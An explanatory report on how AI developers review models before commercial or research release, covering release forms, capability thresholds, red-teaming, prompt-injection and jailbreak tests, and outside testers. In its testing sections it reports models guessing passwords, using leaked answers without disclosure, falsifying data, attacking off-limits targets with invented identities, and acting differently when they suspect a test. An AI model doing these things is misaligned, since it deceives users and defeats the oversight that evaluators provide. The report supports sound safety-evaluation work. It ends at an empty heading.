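# Safety Review of AI Models Before Commercial Deployment and Before Research Release

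## What is being released, and what can be changed afterwards

In a safety review, a developer tests an AI model, adds protections, decides who may have it and records the results before outsiders can use the model. Companies review models they sell, and both companies and academics review models and papers they give away. Reviewers look for many of the same faults in both cases, but the cases differ in how much the developer can still do about a fault it missed.

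### The parts of an AI product

Suppose an online furniture shop wants an assistant to answer customers' questions about deliveries. It rents a language model from an AI company and does no training itself. The shop's website sends each question to the model over the internet and receives text back, and the shop pays by the amount of text.

The *model* is the trained network. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, describes it as something that turns an input into an output using a set of numbers, the *weights*, whose values come from training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power has the model.

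The shop's customers use a *product*, which consists of the model, the shop's instructions (stick to furniture, be polite), a tool that looks up orders, filters, a chat window and a person who checks the logs. The AI company is the *provider*, because it develops the model and makes it available. The shop is the *integrator*, because it builds a product on a provider's model. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) divides these roles more finely, with separate names for firms that adapt models, firms that host them and firms that build applications. One shop can do two of these jobs.

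A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers the chance of harm. Some safeguards are built into the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests. Others are outside it, such as a filter for abusive text, a cap on refunds, or a limit on who may sign up. Someone who has the weights can remove all the outside safeguards and, with a little further training, much of what is built in.

One model can also be used in products with very different safeguards. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of partners doing defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both have the same underlying model.

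In outline, the provider's staff pick a *release candidate*, the version they intend to ship, and *red-team* it, meaning that people or programs try to make it fail. They may also test a *helpful-only version*, one without trained refusals, because a model that declines to explain a cyberattack may still be capable of carrying one out. They compare the results with *capability thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, that call for stronger safeguards. Then they judge the *residual risk* that remains with the safeguards in place, decide whether to release the model, and publish a *system card* reporting the tests, the safeguards and the decision.

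### Six forms of release

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged release on a scale, from systems that nobody outside the company can use to systems whose components can all be downloaded. The researcher Shevlane calls the controlled part of that range *structured access*. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes it as access through an interface where the developer can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access.

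The form of release affects how well a developer can monitor how people use the model, fix faults, refuse users, and withdraw the model. The table lists the forms of release from most developer control to least.

| Form of release | Watch use? | Fix a fault? | Refuse a user? | Withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use inside the company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preview for selected users | Yes, if the developer keeps records | Yes | Yes, before they start | Yes |
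| Product or paid interface | Partly | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes, after identifying them | Yes, at a cost to customers |
| Weights for approved researchers | Only through what they report | Only if they install the new version | Only before the download | Only by agreement |
| Open weights | No | Only for those who install the new version | No | No |
| A paper alone | No | No | No | No |

In a preview, the developer gives access to outsiders it has chosen. Access to Claude Mythos Preview on Amazon Bedrock was limited to an allow-list of organisations, with priority for companies and open-source maintainers whose software affects hundreds of millions of people (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026). A preview may also be held at a government's request. The US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according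 to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

With a product or paid interface, the provider keeps all four powers, though each is somewhat difficult to use. Watching requires records. The page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists 30 days of data retention as the default for safety monitoring, but some customers who already had a no-retention arrangement can keep it for now. The provider of the furniture shop's model sees the text exchanged but learns rather little about the shop's customers.

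Refusing access to one class of user can be even harder. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everybody. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a retrained filter, which blocked more harmless requests than the old one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and a company will hesitate to cut off that many users voluntarily.

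A developer that gives weights to approved researchers can choose who receives them, but afterwards can control their use only by contract. Solaiman considers gated downloads an unreliable technical control because researchers share things with each other, though a gate still creates some obstacle. Weights can also leak. Stability AI first let people try its image generator Stable Diffusion on hosted servers and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

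*Open weights* are weights that anyone can download, run and modify. The developer can take them off a website, but, as NTIA notes, people who already have copies can still share them. The French company Mistral AI published one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call such releases one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Takedown requests are more useful against the largest models than against small ones, because the largest need data-centre hardware. The developer's loss of oversight also has a benefit, since the furniture shop could run an open model on its own machines and never send a customer's message to the developer.

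A paper comes last because a developer that publishes only a paper keeps full control of its own model but has no control over the models other people train from the description. Those people have to spend money and computing power on training, so a paper can be the least controllable release without being the most dangerous.

### Why the four powers decide how much testing comes first

Suppose nobody noticed that the shop's assistant writes convincing scam emails in the shop's name when asked in a certain way. If the shop rents the model, the provider may detect the unusual traffic and add a filter that afternoon. The filter would also protect every other integrator, without any work on their part. If the developer published the weights, it can post a corrected version for the shop to install, but a scammer who has the old version can keep using it.

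The total harm is roughly the harm per day multiplied by the number of days the fault stays usable. Testing lowers the chance that the fault is released, and the four powers reduce the number of days. A developer that gives up these powers has little besides testing to rely on, so it has to know more before release. Tse and colleagues draw this conclusion for dangerous capabilities, arguing that test results should trigger extra precautions earlier for open-weight models than for models behind an interface, where restricted access reduces some of the risk. Three of that framework's eight contributors work at Z.AI, which publishes open weights itself, so the recommendation is unlikely to be an attempt to hold back competitors.

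The rule needs two qualifications. First, some harm is done before anyone can react. If a model gives someone a working method for making a dangerous pathogen, closing the account the next morning does not take the knowledge back, so keeping the weights private is a poor reason for light testing. Second, open weights let many more people look for faults with the same tools an attacker would use, which makes faults easier to find, although openness also makes them harder to remove.

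Most research on what these models can do uses models that have already been released. As NTIA pointed out, the evidence that would justify withholding weights might therefore arrive only after release. One way around this is to start with a small or reversible release and learn from it.

### GPT-2 and the move to paid interfaces

OpenAI tried the small version in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (in practice, weights), trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word. In OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company held back the full model because people might use it for misleading news, impersonation, spam or phishing. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version. The rest followed in steps over nine months:

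- February: 124 million parameters
- May: 355 million
- August: 774 million
- November: the full 1.5 billion

This was a *staged release*. The term now covers any release that gives access to a few users first and widens it as evidence comes in. OpenAI staged GPT-2 mainly by model size, and used the time between releases for research with four outside institutions. In a Cornell University study, people rated the credibility of the model's text at 6.07 out of 10 for the May version, 6.72 for the August version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. This was an early argument from *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Less reassuringly, researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies.

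Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, recorded a largely negative reaction to the exercise among academic researchers, including the complaint that the model was nothing special.

Staging the release gained time, and OpenAI had promised little more than that. The company knew from the start that others could reproduce the work, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, though none had yet published a model of the full size. OpenAI's finding in November of "no strong evidence of misuse so far" is weaker than it sounds, because each public stage was an open-weights release and the company could not see what people did with their copies. It also conceded that it could not know of every threat. Staging let OpenAI choose when to release each model, but the company could not withdraw a model after releasing it.

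OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private when it released the model in June 2020. It offered access through an API, which lets other companies' software send text to the model and receive replies. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the revenue would pay for research, few outsiders could afford to run so large a model, and the company could respond to misuse. It started with a private trial and reviewed each customer's application before it went live. The furniture shop would have had to explain who its users were, how open-ended its assistant was and how it planned to deal with abuse.

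Commercial and safety reasons both favored this choice, so it is hard to know how much the safety reason mattered. OpenAI was later able to use these powers. OpenAI (2024) told NTIA that it and Microsoft had disrupted state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If OpenAI had published the weights of those models, the same hackers could have run them on their own hardware without dealing with the company.

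### The argument for iterative deployment

This experience led OpenAI to develop the principle of *iterative deployment*, which means releasing more capable models in gradual steps and using what happens at each step to make the next one safer. A developer can test only for the faults it thinks of, in conditions that never quite match real use, and users will try things that testers did not, some of them harmful. Some faults will therefore appear only in use, and it is better to find them early, on a small scale, while the developer can still react.

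Decent evidence supports the middle of that argument. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had prepared mainly for political disinformation but ended up stopping hundreds of people who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of the model's answers because it thought long articles were the danger, but a pilot study showed that the cap had little effect on rule-breaking.

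OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks, during which staff saw failures that the existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored access for some staff.

OpenAI's business depends on deploying models, and these accounts do not include how often its tests caught a fault in time. Still, a company has little reason to invent failures in its own tests. The evidence supports limited, monitored use in addition to testing, but not a reduction in testing.

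The argument also depends heavily on the four powers. A developer that cannot watch its model in use will learn slowly, and it cannot act on what it learns unless it can pause the model. OpenAI has claimed that weight releases also bring the benefits of iterative deployment, but the lessons from them mostly help the next model, since the faulty one stays in circulation. The approach also assumes that the early faults will be small enough to survive.

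That last assumption underlies a disagreement about how to interpret GPT-2's release in 2019. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* presented the company's caution as disproportionate for so weak a model, and as suited to a world where powerful AI arrives in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, argued that it was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each one (Fortune, 2025). Brundage seems right about the method, but the release differed from later practice because OpenAI could not reverse any of the increments.

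Developers now also stage releases by who can use a model and what safeguards it has. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a handful of organisations, then released a public version with safeguards less than three months later.

### Why "commercial" and "research" are not opposites

*Commercial deployment* means letting customers use a model through a product or a paid interface while the provider keeps the weights. *Research release* means publishing a paper, code, a demonstration or weights mainly so that others can study or build on them. One model can be released in several of these ways. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy for much the same reason.

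GPT-2 was released as research, and by July 2019 another developer had built a code-completion tool on it. Claude Mythos Preview was labelled a "research preview" but reached users through Amazon's commercial cloud. A company can also publish a base model's weights and sell a customised version as a closed product. Each of these routes needs its own review, and the amount of testing should depend more on who will hold the weights than on whether anyone will pay.

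Labeling a model as research when it will later be sold can weaken safety decisions as early as the preparation of training data. OpenAI went on to sell access to GPT-3, but its staff admitted in 2022 that they had first thought of the model as an internal research artifact, and so had filtered toxic material out of its training data less aggressively than they might have.

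## Testing the model and its safeguards before release

A provider tests a model in five steps. Staff list the harms they want to prevent, choose a version of the model to test for each harm, measure what the model can do, measure how it behaves when people use it, and then attack the safeguards. The ability tests come early because their results determine how strong the safeguards must be.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one such programme in more than 200 pages. Fable is the public configuration and Mythos the restricted one, as in version 5. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and had a commercial interest in the model, though it reports a fair number of unflattering results. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced a successor in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the successor's card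 under much the same headings.

### Listing the harms

Testers need a *threat model*, which describes who might do harm, what they can already do and what the AI model would add, because "biological weapons" is too broad a category to test. Anthropic has two threat models for biology and chemistry, each with its own capability threshold. A model reaches the known-weapons threshold (CB-1) if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the novel-weapons threshold (CB-2) if it can replace the few world-class specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new weapons.

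The company also has thresholds for cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and the automation of AI research. Its thresholds can change between releases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an update to the novel-weapons threshold among recent changes to the company's policy.

For everyday harms, Anthropic tests requests in 16 areas of its usage policy, including illegal drugs, self-harm and violent extremism, and reports how often the model responds well. It sets no pass mark for these rates and mostly compares them with those of earlier models. That is reasonable when the amount of harm depends on how often the model responds badly, but the rates could decline slowly from one model to the next without ever falling below a published minimum.

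### Choosing the version to test

An ability that a model refuses to use still matters, because someone may later bypass the refusals or steal the weights. Testing the model without its safeguards gives the provider an estimate of the worst case. Tests of the risk from ordinary customers should keep the safeguards on, because those customers receive the model with them.

The cyber results show how much a model's available abilities can differ with and without safeguards. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw) in 245 of 250 attempts against the code engine of an old version of the Firefox browser. The test left out some of the browser's defences. Claude Opus 5, another recent Anthropic model, succeeded in 131. Fable customers get very little of this ability, because filters detect cyber requests and on most interfaces pass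 them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore treats Fable's cyber ability as equal to the older model's. If Anthropic had tested only Fable, it would have had little idea of what the model could do without the filters.

The card's main tests used these versions:

| Test | Version | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expert biology exercises and known-weapons tests | Mainly an earlier helpful-only snapshot | Refusals would lower the scores |
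| Novel-biology design tests | Final Mythos 5.1 | Refusals were less of an obstacle |
| Cyberattack ability | Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off | Shows the underlying ability |
| Influence campaigns | Helpful-only version | The finished model refuses the task |
| Harmful requests and mental health | Final model, with and without the consumer app's instructions | Shows what consumers and developers each start from |
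| Prompt injection | Fable 5.1 with its filters | Matches what most users have |

A *snapshot* is a copy of the model saved at some point in training. Testing several snapshots gives early warning and shows a trend, but an early one may be less capable than the released model. The helpful-only version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, and Anthropic suspects that it reasoned somewhat worse than the final model. Anthropic's labelling is also not entirely consistent, because it introduces its summary of the risk findings as results from the final snapshot but explains in the detailed account that several biology scores came from the earlier helpful-only one.

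A low score could also come from *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately does badly. Anthropic had a grader model look for signs of this in 500 transcripts from the known-weapons tests and 300 from the cyber tests, and the grader rated none above 1 out of 10. This was a light check, since the grader could catch only what appeared in the text.

A developer that plans to publish weights has one more version to consider, which is the model after outsiders have retrained it.

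### From biology scores to a judgement

Two of the automated known-weapons tests are long tasks in which the model plans how to obtain a dangerous virus. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on them, above the 0.80 mark Anthropic had set for notable ability. On a virology test that includes images, it scored 0.58, compared with 0.59 for its predecessor, Mythos 5, and an average of 0.221 for experts. In another test, the model tried to design DNA that would pass the safety screening at companies that make DNA to order. It met every criterion for one of ten pathogens, far short of the level of concern. Anthropic plans to retire that test because it doubts that the scores indicate whether a design would work.

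A score above the mark is a warning, but does not by itself mean that the model has crossed the threshold, because the tests measure plans and answers on a computer and the threshold concerns what a person could do with the model's help. Anthropic concluded that the model may cross the known-weapons threshold, admitted that it was hard to be sure, and treated the model as if it had crossed, as it had done with earlier models. This decision means applying real-time filters, control over who gets exemptions, payments for people who report ways round the safeguards, and security against theft of the weights. The company already had these protections for earlier models, so being cautious required relatively little extra work.

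The novel-weapons judgement was harder. Anthropic used two automated tests of predicting or designing biological sequences, built with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. Dyno had given one test to 57 people from the top of the job market, and the model's average score beat at least three quarters of them. One of its eight attempts beat the best human at prediction. In the other test, the model used its own knowledge to outperform a specialised protein model. Anthropic regards these skills as necessary but not sufficient for the novel-weapons threshold, so passing both tests did not show that the model had reached it.

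The decision rested on evidence from human experts, who worked through catastrophic scenarios with the helpful-only version of the model and rated how much it helped, from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model the top score. The chemists' disagreement suggests that a small panel gives only a rough measure.

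The results of a defensive exercise were more worrying. Five biologists, each paired with an AI expert, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the five teams included a plant-disease specialist. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have done the task without the model. Anthropic accepted that in this scenario the generalists had largely made up for their lack of expertise, although the specialists kept a small advantage in spotting technical details.

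The company still judged that the model had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold, and gave four weaknesses as its reasons:

- It rarely produced new ideas, and tended to return to the same design.
- It built on a user's poor plan where an expert would have challenged it.
- It sometimes misreported what published research had found.
- It presented guesses as firm figures and proposed plans that ignored practical limits.

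Users got better answers when they knew enough to object to the model's errors. Other users continued with the errors uncorrected. The best argument for the company's judgement is that a model is a poor replacement for an expert if only an expert can catch its mistakes.

A weakness of the argument is that the experts saw these faults mainly in the helpful-only version. Anthropic suspects the faults are milder in the final model, which would make it more capable than the exercises suggested, and says this modestly reduces its confidence. It gave Mythos 5.1 the same expanded biology safeguards as Mythos 5, which are stricter than those on its weaker models, so there is some room for error in the judgement.

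### When a test is saturated

A test is *saturated* when models score so close to the maximum that testers can no longer tell how capable they are, as happened with the manipulation test. Anthropic's upper manipulation threshold describes a model that can run a deceptive influence campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

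In the test, a helpful-only version ran multi-week campaigns on simulated social media, with obstacles such as account bans. One aimed to discourage voting and the other to inflame social divisions. At the highest difficulty, the model's median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 24.0 and 23.5 for Mythos 5. These scores fall in the range that Anthropic associates with the upper threshold.

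Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive. The scores were at or near the test's ceiling, and the targets were simulated by another Claude model, so nobody knows whether real people would have trusted the accounts or changed their minds. A harder simulation would solve only the ceiling problem. The company is strengthening its safeguards while it builds a more realistic test. The finished model, with its refusal training, declined both campaigns.

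Anthropic dealt with other outgrown tests differently. It replaced a cyber test with a harder one. Recent models had passed the best human scores on many AI research tasks, so Anthropic stopped running those tasks and relied mainly on its staff's experience of working with the model. It also uses a newer test in which the model diagnoses real engineering problems from the company's past. Anthropic expects a model that could replace its research staff to score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. Staff experience may well be better evidence than an outgrown test, but outsiders cannot easily check it.

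Anthropic treated the known-weapons threshold as crossed after an unclear test result, but when a manipulation test was also unclear, it left open whether the model had crossed that threshold. This may be partly because the company had a full set of biology safeguards ready. Still, a saturated test cannot show that a model is below a threshold, and a provider that leaves the question open accepts some risk.

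### Measuring behaviour with and without product instructions

Behaviour tests measure how the model responds to requests. In the simplest tests, testers send single requests, some harmful and some harmless, in seven languages. To test longer conversations, policy experts describe a user's character, aims and tactics, another model plays that user, and a grader judges whether the tested model behaved well throughout.

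Anthropic ran these tests on the bare model, as a developer receives it, and again with its consumer app's *system prompt*, the instructions a product gives the model before the user's first message. Neither version had the additional filters Anthropic uses in production.

| Measure | Bare model | With the app's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to single harmful requests | 94.67% | 99.53% |
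| Refusals of single harmless requests | 0% | 0.34% |
| Good handling of long conversations about suicide and self-harm | 60% | 94% |
| Good handling of long child-safety conversations | 84% | 100% |
| Good handling of long election conversations | 90% | 88% |

The bare model did slightly worse on single harmful requests than Opus 5, which scored 96.34%. Most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs, where the model refused the explicit request and then offered related practical detail to reduce harm. Anthropic grades such answers strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use.

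The largest change was in conversations about suicide and self-harm. The bare model's 60% has a margin of error of 14 points, so it is not clearly better than Mythos 5's 54%, but the rise to 94% is much too large to be noise. Reviewers also noticed that the model sometimes agreed that self-harm can bring relief, though always in responses that discouraged self-harm. Before launch, Anthropic added an instruction against describing self-harm as effective, which partly fixed the problem. A provider can make this kind of change late, whereas a retrained model would need to be tested again.

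The instructions are part of the app, so the furniture shop rents the model without them and starts from the results in the left-hand column. A customer in distress may well write to the shop's assistant. Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable protections, but instructions don't solve every problem, as the election results show.

Other behaviour tests look for harm that nobody requested. In about 4,100 simulated sessions, one model probed Mythos 5.1 for misconduct and another scored the results. Overall, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5.

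Anthropic also examined the training and found that some computer-use tasks had rewarded the model for guessing passwords when it met a login screen. In a follow-up test, Mythos 5.1 and every other Claude model tested tried to get past the login in every run. Anthropic had originally checked the tasks with older models that were not capable enough to find the tricks. It withdrew about half of its computer-use tasks from future training, but too late to change Mythos 5.1's training.

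### Testing honesty

A model's factual errors, deliberate falsehoods and concealment of how it reached an answer each need a separate test. On a quiz without web access, Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was about the same.

Another test measures whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Mythos 5.1 did worse than other recent Claude models. When a system prompt told it to promote a conspiracy theory, such as the claim that the moon landing was fake, it often did so because it judged the harm to be low, even though it had written in its reasoning that the claim was false. Following product instructions made the model less honest here but safer in conversations about self-harm, so an integrator can change its behaviour for better or worse.

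Anthropic also gave Mythos 5.1 coding tasks in which the solution had been left in the files. The model used the leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time, less often than Opus 5. In the simulated sessions, however, it was less likely than earlier models to claim that it had finished work when it had not, a contrast that a single honesty score would have hidden.

### Testing for prompt injection

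In a *prompt injection*, someone hides hostile instructions in material that the model reads while working for somebody else. For example, a scammer could use the delivery notes of a furniture order to tell the shop's AI assistant to send out other customers' addresses, and the assistant might obey as though the shop had asked.

Anthropic ran these tests on Fable 5.1 with its filters on, including the one that sends cyber requests to Opus 4.8. On a benchmark of fixed attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time, against 4.8% for Opus 5 and 9.2% for the best model from another company. But when Anthropic used an automated attacker that had trained on the test's 40 coding scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, it succeeded in 56.87% of attempts, and at least once in 38 of the scenarios.

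Anthropic considers the trained attacker more powerful than a real one, who would know less about the target and risk detection with each attempt. That is fair, but a fixed benchmark does not account for real attackers adapting. Adding detectors that inspect incoming material for hidden instructions cut the success rate to 12.80%, although the attacker still succeeded at least once in each of 36 scenarios. In a separate browser test, attacks succeeded in 2.64% of attempts without extra safeguards and in none with the full set.

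In the coding tests, every successful attack by the trained attacker came through Opus 4.8, which had answered about 64% of the requests, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A filter meant to stop customers from misusing the model had unexpectedly made them more vulnerable to other people's attacks. Anthropic could find this only by testing the model and its safeguards together, and it is now working on how the filters interact.

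### Attacking the safeguards

In the last step, testers act as users who want to get around the protections. In Fable's cyber protection, a detector checks signals inside the model on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps determine whether to block it. Testers first check how many known harmful requests the filters catch and how many legitimate ones they block by mistake. Then they look for *jailbreaks*, ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

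Anthropic judges a jailbreak's severity by how much it adds to what the attacker could already do, how many kinds of harmful task it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that works once, after days of effort, and reveals only what a search engine would is a minor problem, while an easy method that works for every kind of harmful task would be critical.

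Much of the attack testing is automated. A helpful-only model plays the attacker and gets 400 calls to the protected model. It is told when a filter has blocked it and can return to an earlier point to try something else. An attack counts as a success only if a program confirms that it achieved its goal inside a sealed test environment. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as Fable 5. Outside testers also attacked the safeguards, and neither they nor Anthropic found a critical jailbreak. The company describes breaking the safeguards as "extremely difficult, though not impossible". The strength of this evidence depends on how thoroughly the testers searched, and attackers will have far more time after release than testers had before it.

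Stricter filters also block more legitimate work. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1's cyber ability had grown. As a result, Fable 5.1's filters block more harmless security work than Opus 5's do, though less than Fable 5's did. They let customers look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but block the same search in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to look.

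## Having outsiders test the model

Anthropic chose most of the questions and judged most of the answers in the tests described so far, and it stood to lose money if the launch was delayed. Outside testers have less reason to want a good result, and they may know things the company's staff don't.

### What outsiders add

The results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, show why a second set of tests is useful. OpenAI gave the model very hard hacking exercises and planted easier targets that it was not supposed to attack. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on these targets in 55.4% of attempts, while Astra never attacked them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for a similar fault by simulating a hacking exercise in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System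 Card* (2026), Astra went after targets on the simulated internet in 60 of 499 runs. In some runs, it invented identities to win the trust of software developers and then offered them malicious code.

When AISI stated more clearly that the internet was off limits, this happened in only 2 of 500 runs. Astra also often suspected it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently on a real network. Still, OpenAI's tests had found no attacks of this kind, whereas a team with a different idea of what could go wrong found them in 12% of runs.

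AISI had seen something similar actually happen. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes AISI's tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5, with internet access on and the cyber safeguards off. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of them. In one case, an agent offered harmful code to the maintainers of a real open-source project, but a human rejected it. Outside testing can therefore cause incidents as well as reveal them, and Anthropic paused some external cyber tests afterwards.

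Outsiders can also bring rare expertise. When SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra's helpful-only version on evading biological screening, one of its answers was the first to earn full marks on both criteria. SecureBio's experts read the answer and doubted that the method would be efficient or reliable in practice, which made the result less alarming than it would have looked from the score alone.

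Government testers may also have classified knowledge. Someone with a security clearance can recognise when a model has worked out a secret fact about weapons, which most company employees could not do. The tester may be unable to tell the company why the answer is dangerous. Governments also publish little about these checks, so it is hard to judge how much they contribute.

### Who the testers are

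The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested advanced models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. CAISI focuses mainly on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

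Specialist evaluators each focus on a few risks. METR studies how much AI research a model could do by itself, Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage, and the security lab Irregular tests hacking ability. Providers also hire firms to attack their safeguards. For example, Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs to do this for Fable 5.1.

Early customers test whether a model is good at their own work. The furniture shop, if its provider invited it, could try last month's delivery questions on the new model and find mistakes that no weapons expert would look for. The published results of such trials are weak evidence because a launch announcement is unlikely to include a disappointed customer. In OpenAI's launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, the makers of the coding agent Devin reported excellent results on their own benchmark.

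### What testers can see

Testers who see only a model's outputs have to guess why it behaves as it does. When Apollo tested Astra, the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer, gave Apollo much more reason to doubt the results than outputs alone would have. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning included references to being tested in 41.1% of samples at one effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Given how common these references were and how little time it had, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

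Some testers get a version of the model without safeguards. SecureBio used Astra's helpful-only version to test whether it could reproduce biological AI models from published papers. Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers who attack the safeguards benefit from seeing how the safeguards work. OpenAI told four private red-teaming firms which layer of its protections had blocked each attempt. This feedback, which ordinary attackers do not get, let the firms search for weak points more systematically.

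Some testers also receive internal data. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR reached its judgement independently and ran a few tests of its own, but it relied mainly on this material and on what it already knew about earlier models.

### How long testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing sources, that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test the safety of its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient.

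Published access times allow a partial check of this account. The rows below for Mythos 5.1 and Astra come from the companies' system cards. The other rows come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by the blogger miclchen, who used Claude to collect figures from system cards and testers' reports, spot-checked them, and advised readers to consult the originals.

| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Time |
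|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Red-teamers | About 2.5 months before launch, inferred from dates |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI, Apollo | Less than a week each |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
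| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI; CAISI | 8 days; a one-week window |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; a one-week window |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days |

The table broadly supports the Financial Times report, although METR had two or three weeks with o3 and o4-mini, which is longer than "days" suggests. Testing periods lasting months have not returned since. GPT-5 got a relatively long test, but several later models got a week or less. Many developers don't publish testing times, so the table may not be typical. Testers also often receive an earlier snapshot of the model than the one customers get.

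Some testers can now see more of a model in the time they have. Google's outside testers had "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024 but could see only its outputs, whereas Apollo could read Astra's reasoning on two of its three days of testing. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most serious risks. Among the models since then, only GPT-5, which METR received four weeks before launch, comes close to that.

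More access does not fully make up for less time. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected to need significant time to develop the right experiments. AISI did not finish its tests of whether Astra could evade monitoring during long tasks. Short tests can still find serious faults, but finding none is weaker evidence of safety than it would be after a longer test.

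### What outsiders found in three launches

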